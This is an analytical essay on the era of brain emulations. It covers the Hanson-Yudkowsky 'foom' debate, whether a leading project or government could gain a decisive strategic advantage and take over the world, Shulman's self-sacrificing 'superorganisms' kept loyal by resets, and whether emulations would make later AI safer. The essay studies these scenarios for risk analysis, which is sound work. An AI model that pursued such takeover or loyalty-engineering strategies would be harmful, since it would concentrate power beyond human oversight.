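Hanson defended this view in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the debate ran on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two debated again on stage in June 2011. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI improves itself and pulls far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Most of the debate was about AI built from scratch. On emulations, Hanson's main opponent was Carl Shulman,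 who later became a visiting fellow at the institute.

### Why Hanson expects rivals to keep up

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson imagines a race to build the first working emulation. Most projects fail, but one eventually produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. The news brings enormous investment to its competitors. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects rivals to copy what worked, and he doubts the winner would be much more than a year ahead. The winner still has to make its emulation cheap, satisfy regulators and persuade people to work with it, and another team might do all of that sooner.

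This argument assumes that progress comes mostly from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. Suppose engineers make emulations 1,000 times cheaper to run. If they do it through 1,000 equal improvements, each one cuts costs by about 0.7%, so a team that finds one first gains almost nothing. With three tenfold improvements, the first team to find one can run ten times as many workers as its rivals for the same money. Hanson expects a few key insights to bring large gains, but most gains to come from small improvements.

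In *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists 15 reasons to doubt that one small AI team could take over the world (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Several are about innovation in general. For example, he writes that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites often support his claims much less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

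Hanson allowed for an exception in the 2008 debate. If one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit". That order is quite plausible, since the data for brain models may well arrive later than cheap computing. Completing the model would then make huge numbers of cheap workers possible almost at once. If hardware is the last piece instead, costs will fall gradually and rivals will have years to prepare.

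### Would the leader sell its emulations or keep them?

Shulman argued that the leading project would put its first emulations to work on improving emulation. Let s be the researcher-years spent on the design so far, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Better designs let the same hardware run more researchers, which speeds up the next improvement. If the number of researchers per unit of hardware rises in proportion to the project's knowledge, that knowledge doubles at a steady pace, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. If improvements get harder to find and that number rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman expected a national government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms, which would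 increase its hardware overnight.

The argument works only if hardware is cheap. Shulman assumed the project might already employ thousands of human researchers, but by the 2026 memo's estimates, all of today's AI chips together could run only about 2,000 emulated researchers.

Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". A firm that keeps its emulations for research gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so their work isn't free. He added that if supplying itself gave a firm a big advantage, firms would merge into huge conglomerates, but conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up. James Miller, another participant, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could raise the money it needed. Hanson also quoted a 1999 essay in which he wrote that people who imagine one group taking over forget how much each advance depends on work done elsewhere.

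Shulman replied that whoever has the only cheap design gets a far higher return on research spending than anyone else, and that selling the technology would give away the secret. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies sell services and keep their code private, so a leader might earn money without losing its secret. Hanson is right about opportunity cost, but that doesn't show that selling would earn more than keeping a monopoly for another few months.

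They also disagreed about how governments would respond. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Hanson said that firms and nations would adopt emulation as they adopt any cheaper technology, and that it was nothing like nuclear weapons, which are only good for war. He warned that "a total war is a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who expect one have to prepare for it. Shulman is more convincing on nationalisation, since an army could use cheap copies of its best engineers and pilots. But nationalisation wouldn't produce a singleton if several governments had their own projects.

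### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two economies are the same size, and each doubles every month once it switches to emulated workers. If one switches six months before the other, it doubles six times in the interval, so it is 2⁶ = 64 times as large when the other switches. That ratio holds while both keep doubling monthly. In general, a lead of L months multiplies the leader's relative size by 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time in months.

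| Head start | Doubling every month | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 times as large | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
| Six months | 64 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| One year | 4,096 times | 4 times | 2 times |

This is awkward for Hanson, who expects the economy to double monthly and the leader to be up to about a year ahead. At that growth rate, a year's lead could make the leader thousands of times larger than its rivals. His best defence is that growth would take time to reach that speed. If the first doubling takes several years, as Binder expects, rivals can catch up while a year's lead still gives little advantage.

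The leader's starting size matters too. After six monthly doublings, a company that started with 0.1% of the world economy would still be only about 6% as large as everyone else combined. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI company that somehow acquires $1 trillion of physical capital when the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to overtake the rest. Forethought thinks a company is unlikely to manage this but that a leading country could.

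The 64-fold gap assumes that the second economy gets nothing from the first for six months. If it could rent the leader's emulations after two months, the gap would be only fourfold. The leader would have good reasons to rent them out, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are abroad. Forethought gives the example of American AIs teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build more. Emulated engineers could teach foreign workers in the same way.

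If foreigners own 30% of the leader's economy, they own 19.2 of its 64 units. Adding their own economy of 1 unit gives them 20.2, while the leader's residents have 44.8, only 2.2 times as much. But the leader's government could tax or confiscate foreign shares, so investment spreads income more reliably than it spreads power.

A rival that copies the leader's leaked discoveries might also grow faster than the leader. If it doubles every 25 days while the leader doubles every 30, it gains a fifth of a doubling each month and needs 30 months to close a gap of six doublings, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole era to last. If it doubles every 15 days, it catches up in six months. A leak therefore helps a rival much more by letting it start earlier than by making it grow slightly faster later.

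*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* identifies a flaw in its author's earlier argument that a lead of between four months and three years could give one group a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), the ability to take over the world. The argument assumed that a three-year lead would stay a three-year lead as progress sped up. But if most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the speed-up helps everyone, and rivals cover the same ground in much less time. The review compares this to two cars with a strong wind behind both. The distance between them may grow slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks.

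In the extreme case where all progress is shared, a six-month lead in today's economy, which doubles every 15 years, is worth about 2%. It is still worth 2% when growth speeds up. The lead could therefore be worth a factor of anywhere between 1.02 and 64, depending on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter objects that people leak and spy at human speed even when the leader's research runs 100 times faster. This is a serious problem for Hanson because a rival without emulations would have only human spies and engineers to study what fast emulations had invented.

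Some historical evidence supports each outcome. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* says that makers of language models have "so little moat" that a competitor soon releases something better and takes their customers. But the Industrial Revolution spread very unevenly. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could divide countries in the same way. However, a multipolar world needs only a few powers to keep up, and several countries did catch up with Britain.

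Steady growth keeps the ratio between two economies constant, but accelerating growth widens it. Forethought models acceleration with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it is 11 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new steady rate, which would preserve the balance of power better than a curve like Roodman's.

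Even on the accelerating path, no country could outgrow the rest if the others traded with each other and together made up more than half the world economy. The United States and its allies already make up more than half, so they could in principle shut out everyone else. But a majority of the allies could then do the same to the minority, and this might repeat until few were left. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this.

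### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copying could lead to a single power even if no project starts with a large lead. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Copies who accept deletion are more productive, because their group can use spurs freely. It can also try out changes to the brain model on thousands of copies and delete the failures.
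2. Some people already have suitable values. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman adds that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects.
3. When wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage lets these groups outbid other emulations for hardware.
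4. The group can keep its members loyal. It tests copies in staged situations, chooses a saved state it trusts, and replaces each working copy before its values drift.
5. A country that allows superorganisms outgrows countries that ban them, so the others have to follow or risk being dominated.

Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of dying, but a superorganism would see it as a loss of replaceable copies. If its surviving industry doubled every month, it could restore its numbers in 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months.

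The same methods could help enemies make peace. Two superorganisms that don't trust each other could send joint teams of copies from each side to inspect both territories. Any member could raise the alarm, and messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide codes in them. Resetting the inspectors afterwards would erase any military secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks such treaties could join many superorganisms into a singleton.

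Shulman sees both benefits and great danger in copying one trusted mind billions of times. The copies could staff a police force with an officer for every other resident. A government could use that force to ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or to run a dictatorship that never ends. He therefore wants people to choose and test the first emulations carefully, so that any singleton that forms has humane values.

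### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* in October 2011. He observed that animals and organisations share values closely on small scales, as in a single brain or a team, but much less on large ones, as in a species or a nation. Shared values don't guarantee good coordination. A mind's values also may not be a separate part that engineers can hold fixed while the rest of the mind learns.

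Resetting copies also reduces innovation. Workers who adapt to different jobs learn different things, and merging what they have learned into one mind may be hard. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson adds that evolution has already suited people to loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might make them less mentally agile.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman describes. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. It wouldn't have to share its clan's values to keep that bargain. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason for this to produce worldwide organisations.

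This answers the economic part of Shulman's case well. A clan of lawyers doesn't need to be a superorganism to use short-lived copies, and a firm that reset its researchers every week would lose much of what it paid them to discover. But Hanson's economy relies on spurs for most of its work, so employers there would already be resetting workers in routine jobs.

Hanson's reply is much weaker on war and policing. Guards, inspectors and soldiers can do much of their work without years of experience, and these are the people a ruler most needs to trust. A government could reset its guards every day and let its engineers learn freely. Contracts don't help when the government itself might break them, and Hanson doesn't discuss the joint inspections. He is right that loyalty on a small scale doesn't automatically extend to a whole civilisation, but his examples are people and animals, which nobody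 could copy from a tested state.

In 2008 he also asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Twins and ideologues quarrel, but they live apart for years and nobody restores them to an earlier state. If resets work, the risk of factions depends mostly on what copies come to want within a single shift and on who controls the saved states.

### Competition, conquest and treaties

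Even a stable balance of power might turn out badly. Shulman cites Bostrom's 2004 warning that unrestrained competition between emulations could remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. If engineers can replace a copy's sense of humour with something cheaper to run, clans that do so can undercut those that don't, just as clans willing to live on less can. If engineers keep replacing parts of the mind this way, the last workers might be very productive without feeling anything, even if no clan wanted that result.

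In 1998, Hanson described a similar process in space, which he called "burning the cosmic commons". Colonists who devote nearly everything they have to spreading faster will reach new resources first, so after many generations most colonists might do little else. Yudkowsky cited this in the debate as a reason to prefer a singleton. He added that independent powers would waste huge resources on defence, and that nobody could stop one of them from torturing captive minds on its own computers.

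Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose the right sort, but he worried about the "total war that might be required" to create it. A treaty would avoid such a war. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a multipolar world could unite by agreement after the transition to machine minds. Such a union would prevent wars and arms races and let people use the resources of space in an orderly way. He also considers a second transition, in which several powers survive the first but a further large advance in technology, perhaps invented by emulations, gives one of them the means to dominate the rest.

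A treaty among superorganisms might be easier to enforce than one among ordinary states, but it would have to come early. Powers that have long selected their members for competitiveness may no longer want to protect humour or happiness. Shulman similarly warns that emulations might develop quite inhuman values before they formed a singleton.

### Evidence that could favour either side

Animal emulations will give an early hint of how long one project can stay ahead. If one laboratory produces a convincing mouse emulation and three others repeat the work within months, that will support Hanson's view that projects leak. A lead of several years, based on unpublished methods or data, would favour Shulman, especially if hardware was already cheap enough for human emulations. Governments could also make the leading project harder for rivals to copy, regardless of the science, by classifying brain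 data or taking the project over.

The first human emulations would let researchers test loyalty. They could give copies of one person different jobs for a subjective year, then offer some of them a large reward for betraying the others. They could also test whether copies that are reset every day guard, inspect and do research as well as copies that are allowed to learn. In his reply, Hanson predicts that loyalty will fade as the copies' lives diverge and that resets will be expensive. If guards stay loyal and lose little from being reset, one government could hold power far more securely than any has before. Whether it could also conquer its neighbours would depend on how cheaply they could defend themselves, which researchers can't test with a few copies in a laboratory.

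## AI research by emulations and the end of their era

Emulations would earn wages only while nobody could build a cheaper mind from scratch. Hanson expects software to do a great many jobs but to be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, so employers would still need human-like minds for much of the rest. For example, he expects emulations to enjoy spectacular virtual worlds that rarely contain intelligent artificial characters, because such characters would cost too much. Presumably only another emulation could play one convincingly.

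### Sharing the work with software

In 2019 Hanson predicted that cheap emulations would take back many of the mental tasks that people had recently lost to computers. In the earlier wage example, an emulated lawyer costs one-twentieth as much as a human one, and emulations at that price would win back any job in which software had undercut people by less than a factor of 20. Hanson expected emulations and software to share mental work for a long time after that, with software gradually taking a larger share.

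His reason was the variety of mental work. To put numbers on this, suppose that the logarithm of AI's cost advantage over emulations follows a bell curve across tasks, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Emulations are then cheaper in a share of tasks equal to

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the table, the last two columns show what emulations keep if one standard deviation is a factor of 10 or a factor of 100.

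| AI's typical cost advantage | Varies by a factor of 10 | Varies by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% of tasks | 31% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 million times | One in a billion | 0.1% |

On 2026 figures, AI's advantage over emulations for a lawyer's memo is a factor of over a million. For emulations to keep even a tenth of tasks at a gap of that size, AI's advantage would have to vary across tasks by a factor of about 50,000.

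Hanson's forecast also assumes that AI improves piecemeal, which is only partly true of AI in 2026. Several companies have similar models, so he was right to doubt that a lone team would invent general AI and keep it to itself. But a single language model can write essays, programs and proofs, and when a better version comes out, it replaces the old one for nearly all of these tasks. Hanson lists new versions of software among the technologies that take over almost completely.

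The best remaining support for the prediction is that AI can't yet do some jobs well at any price, such as running a business. The bell curve doesn't include these jobs. If they were well paid and AI still couldn't do them when emulations became affordable, emulations might earn a sizeable share of world income from a small share of tasks.

### Copied and accelerated researchers

Emulations could also work on AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls an economy of emulations unstable for this reason. If human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the economy ends either in AI or in a lasting halt to research.

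In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described how AI research by emulations would start. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire, a project can have one emulated engineer study an unfamiliar subject at high speed and then copy that engineer. The project no longer has to search for experts, and computing hardware becomes the scarce resource.

If N copies of a researcher each run at s times human speed, they do N × s researcher-years of work in a calendar year. Ten thousand copies at 1,000 times human speed would do 10 million researcher-years of work a year, or about 27,000 a day. At $5,000 per researcher-year, as in the earlier wage example, this would cost $50 billion a year, which a large firm or a government could afford. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, it would be impossible, because all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could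 supply only about 10,000 researcher-years per year, even with every emulation running at five times human speed.

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson answers critics who expect AI to follow emulations within hours. They imagine a million copies of researchers who are 100 times better than average, each running at a million times human speed. These copies would do 100 billion times as much research as 1,000 ordinary researchers, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

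Hanson has several replies:

- A million minds at a million times human speed cost as much to run as a trillion at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them.
- The same method would speed up research in most other fields too.
- Star researchers owe much of their record to luck and to being in the right field, so copies of them assigned elsewhere would do less well.
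- Useful progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and where economists have measured it, it looks more like a square root.

If progress grows as the square root of research effort, a 100-billion-fold increase in research would still speed up progress 316,000-fold, and three centuries of work would take about eight hours. The square root therefore isn't enough to defeat the objection. The project's cost is a much better reply. At $5,000 per researcher-year, it would cost $5 quadrillion a year, more than 40 times today's world output. The economy would have to double about 12 times before this was 1% of its output.

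The cheaper project, which uses 10,000 copies, is harder to dismiss. Suppose that AI is halfway to human level when emulations arrive, and that the remaining half would take 1,000 human researchers 150 years.

| | Speed-up | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to research | 10,000-fold | 5.5 days |
| Progress grows with the square root of research | 100-fold | 18 months |
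| Square root, using only the AI chips of 2026 | 3.2-fold | 47 years |
| Proportional, but a tenth of the work can't go faster | 10-fold | 15 years |

If some of the work can't be sped up, the most likely reason is that it depends on experiments. Today's AI developers learn a lot by training large models. A three-month training run would feel like 250 years to an emulated researcher running at 1,000 times human speed, and the researchers would be competing with it for chips. They could work on theory and small experiments while they waited, but nobody knows how much progress they would make that way.

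The dispute depends mainly on how quickly returns to research diminish, and Hanson's evidence is thin. Alexander reports at Slate Star Codex that the study the book cites on research funding covers crop productivity and government money for agricultural research. Hanson also argues that if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and they don't. But countries use each other's discoveries, so comparing them would miss much of the benefit. Still, strictly proportional progress is hard to believe, especially when the researchers are copies of a few people and so tend to have the same ideas.

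### A year or two, or several millennia

Hanson's main answer is that AI research would speed up along with everything else. He expected AI research at its past pace to take about three centuries to reach human level, during which the world economy would double 20 times. If emulations arrive at the halfway point, ten doublings remain. Speeding up the economy and AI research by the same factor shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of doublings.

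| | Doublings left | Length, if output doubles monthly | Length as experienced at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up as much as the economy | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| AI research speeds up twice as much | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Half of growth comes from making more workers and machines | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |

The second row allows for researchers who learn about AI by inspecting and altering emulated brains. Hanson doubts that this would help that much, and compares it to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled code. The third row takes into account that an economy can double by building more of what it already has, without inventing anything.

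Hanson's book also draws on history for its estimate that the era would last a year or two. According to its *Introduction*, about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, 50 to 100 billion were born during the farming era, and a similar number of humans and near-humans were born in the million or so years before that. Hanson takes this as a rough sign that the next era would end after a similar number of lives. This is weak evidence, because there are only three cases and they differ by up to a factor of five.

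An era could end in ten months and still contain dozens of generations of cultural change for the people in it. At five times human speed, though, those ten months would feel like only about four years. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, ten doublings would take a decade, which would feel like 50 years at that speed.

All of these figures depend on how much distance AI has left to cover when emulations arrive. On Hanson's scale, an AI field with 5% of the distance left would need only one more doubling, and if AI covers the full distance before emulations arrive, the era never starts. A commenter under *Researcher Returns Diminish* wrote that the post "has aged badly". That is a fair criticism of its forecast that AI would take centuries, but the argument about relative speeds doesn't depend on that forecast. AI research would still have to outpace the rest of the economy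 to shorten the era as measured in doublings.

In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says he does not know what would follow the era of emulations. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he notes that new ways to calculate and communicate appeared around the middle of each past era and made the next one possible, as writing and mathematics did for industry. He suggests that the equivalent for emulations could be a better language for describing brain states, which would help them share thoughts, or better markets for pooling beliefs. He calls this crude speculation from three data points.

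### Tuning, breeding, merging and cutting up minds

The era could also end without anyone building AI from scratch, if engineers altered emulations until they were little like people. Hanson's book allows for "tweaks", small adjustments that work somewhat like psychiatric drugs. He thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond that.

Selective breeding of emulations doesn't require much understanding of the brain. Shulman describes giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, using the best performers as templates for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Engineers could also alter the brain model at random or to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genes. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

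Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers make 1,000 altered copies of the lawyer. The average change lowers productivity by 5%, with a standard deviation of 3%. The best of the 1,000 will typically be about 4.7% more productive than the original. If each round found equally good changes, ten rounds would make the lawyer nearly 60% more productive. At 1,000 times human speed, a month-long trial takes 44 minutes, so all ten rounds could finish in a working day.

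A month of work would show whether a copy drafts good contracts, but not what it would come to care about after ten years. Testing each generation for ten subjective years would lengthen the programme to about five weeks, and a firm that skipped the test would reach the market first. Breeding would therefore improve output much more reliably than it would preserve values.

Merging would combine two minds, or two copies' separate experiences, into one. Hanson treats it as a variation on his main scenario. If it worked, a thousand short-lived copies, or spurs, could pass on what they learned instead of losing it, and it would be hard to say which minds counted as separate workers.

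Engineers might also cut minds into specialised parts, since an employer who wants contracts checked may need a lawyer's legal skills but not their sense of direction. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread, proposes that anything close to a whole brain emulation would quickly choose to become something else if it could. If emulations were that easy to change, employers would soon buy parts of minds instead of hiring whole emulations. Hanson thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, which makes this less likely because tightly connected parts are hard to remove without damaging the rest. He does expect some emulations to have enlarged or reduced brain regions.

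### Alexander's objection

Alexander thinks competition would very quickly remove most of what is human. He describes a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Eventually its shareholders are automated banks and its customers are other automated companies. Each step is profitable, but in the end the economy grows without benefiting anyone. He attributes this "Ascended Economy" to the writer Nick Land and sees emulations as an early stage of it.

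Hanson's book suggests that emulations might suppress their sexual desires to save time. Alexander expects this to happen almost as soon as the era begins. He also worries that employers would control the reward centres of their workers' brains, which he considers worse than slavery. Research on such changes would be fast, because scientists could target one brain region without side effects on a body, run trials on identical copies, and reload any that died. Even if the changes horrified 99% of emulations, employers could copy the 1% who didn't mind. He expects workers to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

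Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimates how useful human traits are. He argues that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and that letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. These traits evolved because they helped people compete, so Hanson expects engineers to repair and reuse them instead of starting again. His example is Alexander himself, who works full time as a psychiatrist, also writes long, careful essays, and probably wouldn't get more done on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering.

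In *Chace on Age of Em*, a reply to another reviewer, Hanson adds that people on recreational drugs are very good copies of their normal selves but much less valuable at most jobs. If such a small change lowers their value that much, larger changes will usually lower it more.

This is a good argument against crude changes but a much weaker one against breeding, which discards the failures and keeps the rare successes. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that an altered emulation that did the same work with 10% less computing could take over an industry, even if it paid 5% of its wages to the researchers who made it. The length of Hanson's era also weakens his argument, because engineers would have several subjective centuries to accumulate small gains like this.

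How much of a human personality an emulation needs also depends on its work. A manager who deals with clients for years needs most of one, while a spur that checks one contract and then ends has little use for friendship or curiosity. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. He limits his claim to the early part of the era and offers no long-term assurances. He expects the longest-lasting traits to be those that support social life and those that people share with most other mammals.

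### Whether emulations would make later AI safer

Salamon thinks emulations would probably improve the chances of a good outcome from AI. Faithful copies would have human values, whereas an AI designed from scratch might have almost any. Emulations would also have more time to think. If one project is four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, it has 4,000 subjective years to work on safety, compared with 20 at five times human speed.

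Faster computers would also surprise emulations less. Computers keep getting faster relative to people, which makes dangerous AI easier to build. Emulations would speed up along with the hardware, so an AI program would seem to them to run no faster than before. Salamon adds that emulations might take a longer view because they could be immortal, and that they would already have lived through one radical technological change.

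A lead is useful only if the project uses it to work on safety, and competition could make that harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review, agreed that fast emulations would make safety work easier, but he expected them to compete fiercely, with at least some of them altered to have strange and unethical values. The earliest emulations might also be unusually willing to take risks, since they would come from people who volunteered for a destructive scan. Those who agreed to experiments that ruined most of their copies might be even more reckless.

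Altered emulations would start from human values, so the result might be less alien than a badly designed AI. But people can also be cruel, and a damaged human mind with great power might do things an indifferent machine would have no reason to do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that even an accurate emulation would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Its author would still accept that risk because of the danger from AI.

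Salamon is least certain about whether anyone could make emulations arrive first, since the same research could also speed up brain-like AI.

Emulations would also add a dangerous transition of their own. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives without emulations, b the risk from the arrival of emulations, and c the risk from AI that arrives after them. Putting emulations first is safer only if

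1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) < a

If AI alone carries a 30% risk and emulations would halve it to 15%, the arrival of emulations must carry a risk of less than about 18% to be worthwhile. Hanson's upper limit for the chance that emulations exterminate mankind within a year is 30%, well above that threshold. At that limit, the two transitions together would carry a risk of about 40%, compared with 30% for AI alone.
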